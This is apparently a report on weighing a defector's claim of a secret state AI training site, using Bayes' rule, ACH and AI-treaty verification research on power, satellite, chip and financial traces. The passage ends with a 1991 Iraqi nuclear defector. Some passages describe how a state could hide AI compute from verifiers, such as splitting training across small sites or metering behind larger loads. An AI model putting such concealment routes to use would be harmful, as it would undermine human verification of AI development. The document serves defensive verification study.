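Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

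odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

The engineer claims that the state is training a very large AI model at a hidden site. Before the engineer came forward, the service thought there was a 5 per cent chance that such a site existed. This is the prior probability, and it equals odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. All the figures in this example are invented.

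Next, the service estimates how likely it would be to receive a report like this one in each case. It puts the chance that somebody would have come forward by now at 30 per cent if the site exists, and the chance of such a report at 5 per cent if it doesn't, because people make mistakes and invent things. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 19 by 6 gives 6 to 19, so the probability that the site exists is now 6 ÷ (6 + 19), or 24 per cent.

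Many people would find that probability low for a detailed first-hand account. The report has made the claim almost five times as probable, but the claim started out so improbable that it is still more likely false than true. Someone who hears "six times likelier" and concludes that the site probably exists has ignored the prior.

The 24 per cent applies only to the site. Each part of the engineer's story has a different ratio. If the engineer heard about the leadership's plans for AGI from colleagues over lunch, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise a 5 per cent prior to only about 7 per cent.

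Turning NATO grades directly into likelihood ratios can count the same evidence twice, because the number on a report already reflects other evidence. An analyst might set the prior at 5 per cent because nothing else suggests a secret site, then mark the report "doubtful" for the same reason.

The letter is a little easier to convert into a likelihood ratio. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, treat a graded informant as someone who answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, which makes the likelihood ratio *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). They cite an unpublished survey in which 82 intelligence experts, on average, put the chance that a claim is accurate at 93 per cent for an A1 report, 61 per cent for a C3 and 53 per cent for an F3. These give ratios of about 13, 1.6 and 1.1. An A1 report would therefore raise the 5 per cent prior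 to 41 per cent, a C3 to just under 8 per cent and an F3 to less than 6 per cent.

By that reckoning, an untried defector's grade should barely change anyone's judgement. A ratio of 6 would require an informant who is right about 86 per cent of the time, and confidence in that accuracy has to come from the checks on the engineer's identity, access and private knowledge. Karvetski and Mandel's participants, who were not intelligence officers, went further and put F3 at 44 per cent, treating an unknown source as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

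### When a second source agrees

Suppose the accountant from the same project defects to another embassy and also describes the site. The accountant has never spoken to the engineer, and this second report is four times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't. The odds that the site exists rise from 6:19 to 24:19, which raises the probability to about 56 per cent.

But perhaps the accountant only knows about the site because the engineer described it in the canteen. The accountant would then have told the same story whether or not the engineer was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 24 per cent, even if the accountant is completely sincere.

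In general, the ratio for a second report has to be worked out given the first. Here, it is how much likelier the accountant would be to say this if the site exists than if it doesn't, given that the engineer has already said it. If the accountant's report is independent, the engineer's statement doesn't affect the ratio. An accountant who is only repeating the engineer would be equally likely to say it whether or not the site exists, so the second report adds no evidence.

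Often the service won't know whether a second source is independent or is repeating the first. Suppose an independent accountant would report the site 80 per cent of the time if it existed and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't, which gives the ratio of 4, but there is an even chance that the accountant is only repeating the engineer. An accountant who is repeating the engineer would report the site whether or not it existed. The chance of a report is then 90 per cent if the site exists (halfway between 80 and 100) and 60 per cent if it doesn't (halfway between 20 and 100). The ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability that the site exists rises only from 24 to 32 per cent.

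| The second report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the engineer | 4 | 56% |
| Even chance that it copies the engineer | 1.5 | 32% |
| Certainly a copy | 1 | 24% |

So a 50% chance of copying removes three-quarters of the rise that an independent source would have produced. Finding out how the accountant learned of the site could be more useful than another week spent asking what it looks like.

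The error grows quickly with repetition. If the engineer's story reaches the service directly and through two partner services, and an analyst counts all three as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 216 to 19. The analyst would then put the probability at 92 per cent, when the engineer's single account supports only 24 per cent.

The arithmetic is the same for missiles and AI, but copying may be harder to spot in AI. AI researchers read the same papers and the same speculation about rival laboratories, so two defectors who have never met may both be repeating the same blog post.

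### When false reports are common

The ratio of 6 depended on a report like the engineer's being rare if there were no site. Suppose instead that rewards for AI secrets have attracted many fabricators, and that a hostile service is also sending planted sources. With no site, the chance of receiving such a report rises from 5 to 21 per cent. With a real site, it rises from 30 to about 42 per cent, because people also invent stories about programmes that exist. The ratio falls to 42 ÷ 21 = 2, which raises the 5 per cent prior only to about 10 per cent.

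In this version the same engineer gives the same account, but it is worth much less because so many other people could have produced one like it. A service that advertises for AI defectors should expect this loss, which is greater than it would be for centrifuges because technical detail about AI is easier to invent. Checks that few fabricators could pass, such as asking for private facts about the institute, can raise the ratio again.

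### When a search finds nothing

The original ratio of 6 gave odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 per cent. Suppose the service then searches satellite images for the site and finds nothing. It believes that its search would miss a real site 60 per cent of the time. If there is no site, the search will find nothing, assuming that analysts never mistake an innocent building for the target. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6, which lowers the odds to 3.6 to 19 and the probability to about 16 per cent.

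The 60 per cent already allows for the difficulty of finding a secret site. However well the site is hidden, a failed search can't support the claim that it exists. Even a perfectly hidden site would escape only 100 per cent of searches, and a search for a site that doesn't exist would fail just as often. The ratio would then be 1, so the failed search would be worthless as evidence and the probability would stay at 24 per cent.

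The mistake is tempting because a failed search does make a well-hidden site more probable. Of the original 24 per cent, 9.6 points were for sites the search would have found and 14.4 were for sites too well hidden for it to find.

| Possibility | Before the search | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A site that the search would have found | 9.6% | 0% |
| A site too well hidden to find | 14.4% | 15.9% |
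| No site | 76% | 84.1% |

The probability that any site exists has fallen by a third, although the probability of a well-hidden one has risen slightly. An analyst who already believed in a well-hidden site may feel vindicated by that rise. If a site exists, it is now certain to be well hidden, but this doesn't mean that one is likely to exist.

Finding signs of concealment, such as camouflage over a row of cooling units, is different from finding nothing and has its own likelihood ratio.

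False alarms slightly weaken the evidence from an empty search. If analysts would wrongly report a site 10 per cent of the time when there was none, the ratio becomes 60 ÷ 90, and the probability falls from 24 per cent to 17 instead of 16. An empty search would support the claim only if analysts were more likely to report a site when there was none than when there was one.

Repeating the search may add nothing. In the table, a second pass with the same satellites can't rule out anything the first didn't, but a different method might. Analysts faced the same problem before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they had to decide how much weight to give searches that found nothing.

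For AI, the 60 per cent may be too optimistic, because the state could be training its model in an ordinary commercial data centre. If the search would miss a real site 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 24 per cent to 22. Officials told that "an extensive search found no evidence" need to know the miss rate to tell whether the search was informative.

### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

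So far the example has compared the claim only with its opposite, but "there is no such site" covers several different stories that an analyst may want to keep apart. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed, does this with a table. The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows. The explanations must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. The analyst rates each item of evidence for credibility and relevance, then judges whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Only inconsistencies count towards the score, on the theory that evidence can refute an explanation but never confirm it. The analyst treats the explanation with the fewest points against it as the most likely.

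Here is an invented table for the engineer's case. It uses the scoring scheme that Karvetski and Mandel took from a common software version of ACH, in which an inconsistency counts more against a hypothesis when the evidence is credible and relevant.

| Evidence (credibility, relevance) | Secret training site | Ordinary government data centre | Invented story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's job and colleagues are real (high, high) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
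| A shell company bought thousands of AI chips (high, medium) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The engineer says one huge model was in training (low, high) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Satellites find no matching building (medium, high) | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.5 | −4 | 0 |

The top row shows where the method is most useful. The engineer's genuine career fits every column equally well, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Someone who thought only about the secret site could easily mistake it for strong support.

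The total is less impressive. The invented story scores best because an inventor could say almost anything, so nothing contradicts it. The shell company's purchase should count somewhat against invention, since such purchases are presumably more common when there is a secret site to supply. Bayes' rule would account for that difference, but ACH gives both columns a zero and so favours explanations vague enough to fit any evidence. An analyst using ACH could also mark the failed search as "consistent" with a well-hidden site, which would remove the 1.5 points and repeat the earlier mistake.

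### What the tests of the method found

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each participant played an analyst deciding whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence in each case was a background check and statements from two informants with NATO grades, and participants knew that the three items were independent. Some used ACH, and the others had no special method. Before the task, each participant had assigned probabilities to labels such as "likely" or C3, so the experimenters could calculate the answers each person should have given based on those probabilities.

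ACH did not make the answers more coherent. In both groups, the two probabilities for a suspect should have added up to 100 per cent, but their total averaged between 113 and 121, depending on the case. Both groups also changed their judgements much too little in response to the evidence. By their own figures, their conclusions should have been 33 points away from even odds on average, but they were only 13 points away. The cases came in mirror-image pairs that should have received mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers were off by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ACH users also gave worthless evidence, such as a claim with an even chance of being true, about a third of the weight they gave perfect evidence.

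Earlier experiments, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, were no more favourable to ACH. In a 2018 test on working intelligence analysts, those told to use ACH made less coherent and marginally less accurate judgements than those who were not. A later analysis of the same data found that the ACH group was also less likely to use the prior probability. An experiment published in 2020 bears directly on the canteen problem, because ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse.

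Defenders reply that these experiments are too unlike real analysis to settle the matter. Most of them used numerical, perfectly accurate evidence, unlike the evidence case officers work with. Karvetski and Mandel cite Heuer for the intelligence community's usual view that structured techniques may be imperfect but almost certainly do no harm and probably do some good. The 2020 graffiti study was designed to address the complaint about realism, and its vague, graded evidence partly does. But its participants were amateurs who worked alone after one slide of instruction, and it measured whether their answers were coherent, not whether they were correct.

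A better defence of the table is that an empty column headed "What else could this be?" might prompt an analyst to consider an explanation they would otherwise miss, such as the ordinary data centre. The graffiti study could not test this, because the experimenters supplied both explanations in advance, whereas an analyst handling a defector has to think of them. The table also leaves a record that a colleague can challenge. The tests don't rule out either benefit, but they give a service good reason to ignore the totals at the bottom and to be especially careful with rows that may share a source.

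### What if the numbers are guesses?

The inputs to Bayes' rule are guesses too, including the prior of 5 per cent. For nuclear weapons, an analyst can at least count the states that tried to build them in secret and ask how many resembled the state in question. No similar list exists for secret AI programmes, and the ratio of 6 is no firmer than the prior. A sceptic could reasonably say that multiplying two guesses only produces a third, which looks more precise than it is.

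Writing the guesses down doesn't improve them, but it does show how much depends on each one.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 6 | Likelihood ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% | 75% |

Two analysts who conclude 24 and 60 per cent may agree entirely about the engineer and disagree only about how likely a secret site was before the engineer came forward. Another month of interviews won't settle that. If they had written "possible" and "likely" instead, they might have spent that month arguing about the engineer's honesty. The table also shows which conclusions hold even though the inputs are guesses. With a 1 per cent prior, even a ratio of 12 leaves the site improbable, so an analyst who is confident of a very low prior doesn't need to settle whether the ratio is 6 or 12.

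Using a letter grade instead of a number still involves guessing, and it hides how much the guesses differ. Samet's captains took "fairly reliable" to mean anything from 40 to 80 per cent. Under Karvetski and Mandel's conversion, that is a likelihood ratio between 0.67 and 4, so the same C grade could lower the initial 5 per cent to about 3 or raise it to about 17. People in the graffiti study combined even their own stated figures badly in their heads, which is another reason to do the sums on paper.

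The sceptic is right that a minister may take "24 per cent" for a measurement, and that the assumptions behind it can easily disappear between the analyst's desk and the briefing. Samet, who favoured numbers, also doubted whether officers could assign valid ones. Valid ratings would mean, for example, that about 70 per cent of the reports rated at 70 per cent turn out to be true. An officer who predicts attacks on camps can check the predictions within days and learn from the results, but a service that assesses secret AI programmes might wait years for its first result. Until it has some results, it would do better to give the minister a range, such as 10 to 39 per cent, together with the guesses that produced it.

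## Checking a claim against the traces an AI programme leaves

Suppose the engineer now makes a checkable claim that a ministry has secretly paid for a 100-megawatt site in a named valley, where a very large AI model has been training since June 2026. A site that size would use as much electricity as about 83,000 American homes. Building it would take chips, transformers, cooling equipment and people, and these leave traces that don't depend on the engineer's word. Much of the research on such traces comes from papers about how states could verify a future AI treaty.

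Knowing a site's location helps as much as knowing its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two large data centres, concludes that publicly available images are poorly suited to finding data centres but good for following construction at a known place. A defector who can identify the site on a map therefore leaves the service with the easier task.

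### What a 100-megawatt site should look like

Analysts should write down what they expect to find before they look. Otherwise they can explain away any missing evidence by adding details that may be true but that the engineer never gave. If they find no building, they can decide the site is underground, and if they find no purchases, they can decide the chips were smuggled.

Dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and cooling, gives the number of chips. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts would run about 71,000 chips. Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, is close to that assumption, with a capacity of 200,000 chips and an expected 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

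The 1.4 figure suits the H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022. A site that opened in 2026 would more likely use a newer chip, such as Nvidia's B200. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that servers draw about 80 per cent of their rated power and that cooling adds another 30 to 110 per cent, with 60 as a working figure. The table applies cooling overheads of 30 and 60 per cent to both chips. It gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the work one H100 can do.

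| Assumption | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 1.4 | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| H100, 30% for cooling | 1.33 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| H100, 60% for cooling | 1.63 | 61,000 | 61,000 |
| B200, 30% for cooling | 1.86 | 54,000 | 121,000 |
| B200, 60% for cooling | 2.29 | 44,000 | 98,000 |

With 100 megawatts, a site can run fewer chips if they are newer, but it gets more computing from them. A large purpose-built site should cool its chips efficiently, so 54,000 is the best single estimate for B200s. If the engineer insists on both 70,000 B200s and 100 megawatts, at least one figure is wrong, because that many chips would need about 130 megawatts.

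The site would have enough computing power to do what the defector describes. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, running continuously for two years, could train a model using 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times as many as the largest models of 2024 used. On the same generous assumptions, 121,000 H100-equivalents would need about four months.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At that price, 71,000 H100s would cost $2.2 billion. If a B200 costs 50% more than an H100, which is a guess, 54,000 B200s would cost $2.5 billion. At roughly $10 million per megawatt, the building, power equipment and cooling would add $1 billion.

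Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site's cooling must remove almost 100 megawatts. Scaling up Parshall's estimate for 20,000 H100s gives at least 12,500 square metres of floor for the chips and 3,000 for cooling. Real sites can be much larger, and the company Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square metres for its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. If the only building in the valley has 5,000 square metres of floor, the engineer's claim is doubtful.

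A local distribution line carries only about 6 megawatts, so the site would also need a high-voltage connection and a substation, or its own power plant. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so images from 2024 or 2025 should show building work. Converting an existing building can be much faster. In 2024 xAI had the first part of Colossus running about four months after it started work on a disused factory.

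Companies credited 287 people on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. These lists probably omit the people who build and maintain data centres. They also predate much of the automation of AI research, so a 2026 team could be smaller, but the engineer should still be able to name many colleagues.

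### Satellite and thermal images

Images can confirm that a building exists, when work on it began and roughly how big it is. They can also be used to check reported progress. Khazna said in an April 2025 press release that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but images show unfinished foundations that month and steelwork only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". An analyst could check the engineer's dates in the same way against archived images, which the ministry can't alter afterwards.

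A fabricator can look at the same public images, choose a real data centre and invent a story around it. Agreement with those images is therefore weak evidence that the engineer worked there. It is better to ask which hall the operators switched on first, because someone who worked there should know and thermal images might show it.

Estimates of size are rough even for known sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, used the visible cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate its power and got a range of 200 to 500 megawatts. An estimate this rough can distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 10-megawatt one, but it can't reveal that an engineer has overstated a site's power by half.

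Many large buildings that have nothing to do with AI also have cooling towers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Even if every AI site had a tower, one would be only about 2.3 times (1 ÷ 0.43) as likely at a large AI site as at an ordinary building of that size. For smaller buildings, this likelihood ratio could reach 33. A tower hardly helps to distinguish an AI site from an ordinary commercial data centre.

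Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single open analysis, in which a computer program recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. The threshold also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They think nobody can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing its work, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The engineer's site is about that size.

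Thermal images add evidence that a site is running, which ordinary photographs rarely provide. Heat alone does not show that the site is running AI chips, since a smelter would also be hot. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider the heat from AI chips difficult to mask, but suggest a state might do so by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

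### Electricity use

A constant draw of 100 megawatts comes to 876 gigawatt-hours a year. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing nearly that much, about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that at its peak the theft involved about 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with customers' meter readings, looked for the source of any gap, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

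BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, but the ministry may control the utility that supplies the valley. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal the grid data or recruit someone with access to it.

With data on electricity use, analysts could look for a large load that stays level day and night. AI training produces this kind of load, but so do some chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

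The ministry could also put the site behind the meter of a bigger industrial customer. Parshall assumes that the increase would be noticeable unless the host used at least five times as much power as the hidden site, so a 100-megawatt site would need a 500-megawatt host. Only about fifty American industrial sites are large enough to hide even 30 megawatts. Generating power on site would avoid the grid, but generators are visible. Photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site. That July, xAI received approval for only 15 permanent turbines there.

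Electricity use may also help show what the chips are doing. Parshall reports that frequent power readings can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which would test the engineer's most important technical claim. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise its work, and Baker and colleagues consider such measurements too coarse to distinguish one kind of training from another. Even if the readings clearly showed training, the system being trained could be a weather model.

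The ministry may be able to spread the training over several sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Eleven sites with about 5,000 B200s each would use roughly 9 megawatts each, just below the threshold for reliable detection by satellite. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it could get the chips, and that it could afford to pay 30 per cent more for the training. If the ministry has done this, the engineer would be wrong about the valley but might still be right that the programme exists. Eleven sites would also need more builders and maintenance crews, any of whom might reveal the programme.

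### Chip purchases and smuggling

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect others could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The engineer's 54,000 chips would be about 5 per cent of that million, so a worldwide count can't rule the site out.

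Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the total, with help from the owners. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch inferred that 110,000 chips were running at one site, partly from turbines that looked connected and partly from Musk's tweets. Investigators are unlikely to find similar posts about the ministry's site.

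Customs records might show a region importing far more chips than its known data centres could use, but a cloud company stocking up before new export controls would cause the same surge. A ministry using domestic or older chips might cause no surge at all, and smuggled chips wouldn't appear in the records under their real description. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range runs from too few chips to fill the engineer's site to enough for several sites of that size.

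The engineer could make this search much easier by bringing out a few serial numbers. The manufacturer could identify the first buyer, and the service could try to follow the resales from there.

### Following covert money

The accountant who defected from the same project would be more useful here than the engineer. A ledger is easy to forge, so analysts need to check its entries against records the accountant could not have written.

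Analysts can begin with the state's budget. A ministry might fund the programme through a classified line, an inflated ordinary one or a state investment fund. Analysts can compare published totals with the sum of the published items, and look for programmes whose spending has risen without any visible result. An unexplained $1 billion a year would be consistent with the defector's claim, but the money could also be for a new submarine or the rescue of a failing bank. If the ministry used an investment fund, the spending might not appear in the budget.

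The service can next look up the contractor in company registers, which may show when it was founded, who directs it and how much capital it has. A shell company, meaning one with little or no business of its own, looks suspicious if it is eight months old and has just ordered forty transformers. To connect it to the ministry, though, the service still needs a bank transfer, a shared address or perhaps a director who recently left the ministry.

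Banks sometimes provide the missing evidence. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These reports could also expose a front company buying chips abroad in dollars, but they would probably miss a transfer between two of the state's own banks.

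The payments then have to match the equipment. If the accountant's ledger shows $400 million for B200s, that would buy about 8,500 chips at the prices assumed earlier, enough for a 16-megawatt site. Either the ledger is incomplete or the engineer has greatly overstated the site's size. Delivery dates must also fit the claim, since chips that arrived in September 2026 can't have been training a model that June.

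Even a complete chain of payments doesn't prove what the site is for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in American war spending, came across the huge Hanford project in Washington state, which made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave it alone. Truman's investigators could see that the government was spending heavily there, but they didn't know why.

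The payments may also fail to produce a working programme. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, a Chinese chip company founded in 2017 with local government backing, announced a project worth more than $15 billion and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. An accountant who defected from it could have brought out genuine proof of large state payments, yet the company collapsed within a few years without producing chips commercially.

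Tracing money should work about as well for AI programmes as for weapons programmes until the equipment is delivered. After that it works less well, because the chips have so many ordinary uses. A secret purchase doesn't prove that a secret AI programme exists, since officials may be evading export controls for a commercial cloud service or stealing the money.

Invoices for network equipment may be the best financial clue to a building's purpose. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips requires fast connections between them, whereas Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that could run trained text models efficiently with only slow connections outside the group. An invoice for fast links throughout the building would therefore support the engineer's claim about training, although a cloud company might buy them too.

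### Documents, job adverts and people

Other traces come from what officials and researchers write, and what they tell one another.

| Trace | What it can show | What else could produce it | How a service could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notice | A state body wanted certain equipment by a certain date | A routine upgrade, or a tender that nobody won | The ministry gives the contract directly to a trusted firm |
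| Job advert | Somebody needs engineers for a large cluster | A bank or cloud company | Institutes lend their existing staff |
| Paper or patent | Who works together, and on what | Pressure to publish, or a bonus for each patent | The project forbids publication |
| Sudden silence | Several colleagues may have moved to restricted work | New jobs at companies that publish little | Staff keep publishing older work |
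| Intercepted message | What officials tell one another | Rumour or boasting | Officials meet in person |
| Another human source | What leaders want and what the system can do | The same rumour that the engineer heard | Only a small, closely watched group knows |

In the best-known case of a gap in publications revealing secret work, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. He was right, but almost an entire field had stopped publishing at once. A gap is harder to interpret in AI, where leading companies already keep much of their research private. If six co-authors from the engineer's institute stopped publishing in the same month while colleagues working on other subjects continued, that would be better evidence than one person's silence.

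State-backed AI work can also be surprisingly public. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses open sources to document a state-backed plan to deploy AI widely in the city's industry, commerce and supervision of society. Real-world data from these uses would help the AI to improve and perhaps lead to AGI. The project's purpose, normally the hardest thing to establish about a secret programme, appeared in public documents.

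A defector's account of such an effort would therefore be easy to corroborate, but a fabricator could have drawn on the same documents. The stated purpose also calls for caution, since a city competing for investment may describe an ordinary computing project as a route to AGI. The study is good evidence of ambition and organisation but much weaker evidence that the approach will work, and it can't show whether a hidden project exists alongside the public one.

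Papers and patents have similar limits. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records about military uses of AI. Some mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and some mentioned Nvidia chips. The reporters could not establish whether all the products described existed, or whether the military had bought the chips before American export controls took effect. Reuters's 2026 review covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, but these may not all be independent evidence, because one laboratory can produce several papers and a patent from a single grant.

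Analysts could check the engineer's claim by searching tenders from before the defection for the institute's name, then comparing the equipment, dates and officials with the engineer's account. Finding no tender would be weak evidence against the claim if the ministry normally buys secret equipment without one.

Intercepts and other human sources are more likely to reveal the leaders' intentions, but the engineer's disappearance can contaminate both, so messages from before the defection are better evidence. Afterwards, security officials may discuss the missing engineer, and colleagues may guess what the engineer has told foreigners. An intercepted call about a damaging leak would support the engineer's identity and access, but it would not show that the institute was building AGI, because officials would also worry about a leak from an ordinary classified data centre.

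### What verification researchers expect from human sources

The verification papers agree that human sources matter but differ on how far to rely on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues are among the more cautious in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think a state's own intelligence can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not reliably the details of what the chips compute. They consider evidence from personnel useful but not dependable enough to support an agreement by itself. Scher, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

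| Paper | Intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | What outsiders could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Insiders can reveal what sensors miss, but a state may stop them making contact | Large sites and unusual flows of power, chips and money |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective | Probably not a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips |
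| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Helpful alongside other methods | The broad shape of investment in chips and power |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | All three have "unclear effectiveness" | More when a violation involves many people |
| Scher, 2026 | Whistleblowers and intelligence are probably best against covert projects | Not every cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Might fill gaps, but small sites have fewer people who could talk | Most sites above 10 megawatts, unless a state hides them |

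These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because human sources could be the best way of finding a secret project and still be too unreliable for a treaty to depend on. Baker and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the people involved, since whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

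None of the papers tests its ratings against a real hidden AI programme. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among six independent works would be, because Scher wrote or co-wrote three of the six works in the table. The figure of 10 megawatts comes from the one satellite analysis.

Many of the proposals also depend on a treaty. Under one, inspectors could regularly ask employees about undeclared work, and staff could report violations through a protected channel. Without one, the service questioning the engineer can't ask to interview the rest of the institute and can use only methods that work without the state's consent, such as satellites, intercepts, financial records abroad and recruiting a second source. Scher's suggestion of guaranteeing asylum to a whistleblower's family might help with recruitment, but it would also give a fabricator another reason to invent a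 story.

### Software projects that leave few traces

The engineer might instead describe twelve researchers who have found a much better way to train AI models. Such a discovery could matter more than another large data centre, but the claim would be far harder to check.

Scher cites Barnett's study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity for about half of these improvements. Eight H100s fit in one server and, with cooling, use about 13 kilowatts. The server could sit in a university basement, bought with an ordinary equipment grant, and satellites would not detect it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

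Parshall's results from November 2026 make small clusters look slightly easier to find. With data from across the American grid, a cluster of 16 H100s on its own electricity meter would nearly always stand out, because it uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock. It would not stand out if it shared a meter with a large laboratory, and a foreign intelligence service would rarely have such data anyway. A search that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that a project this small doesn't exist.

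The remaining evidence is mostly written records and what people know. Researchers keep notes, code and the results of failed experiments, and the engineer may have copies. Experts could run the code to see whether the method works, but, as with a copied model, a successful test would not show where the method came from.

Small projects tend to grow if they succeed. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher points out, so a team eventually needs many more chips to find out whether it has improved on the best methods. The case officer can ask the engineer where and on what dates the larger test took place, and how many chips it used. If it ran on a shared government cluster, the cluster's job records and staff can help check the account. If there was no larger test, the engineer may be telling the truth about the research, but nobody on the team yet knows whether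 the method works at full scale.

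## Weapons defectors whose accounts were confirmed

Satellite images and ledgers can show that a building exists and that somebody paid for it, but someone usually has to go inside to learn what it is for. In three weapons cases between 1989 and 1995, inspections, official admissions or internal documents confirmed the main part of what defectors had said. Each case also included claims that were wrong or remain unconfirmed.

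### The Iraqi enrichment defector, 1991

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let in inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the nuclear inspections. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), assisted the IAEA and handled the other weapons. On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had nothing covered by the resolution, but nine days later it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities. The first nuclear inspectors arrived on 14 May.

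Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay (1992), write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that an Iraqi fled the country during their visit and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge secret project to enrich uranium. The project used electromagnetic isotope separation, in which machines called calutrons fire a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so separate collectors can catch each kind. Bombs need uranium with a high proportion of uranium-235. Albright and Hibbs (1991) add in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* that the defector was a young man trained abroad. He had gone home in May 1990 to get his family out, but the government pressed him into the programme.

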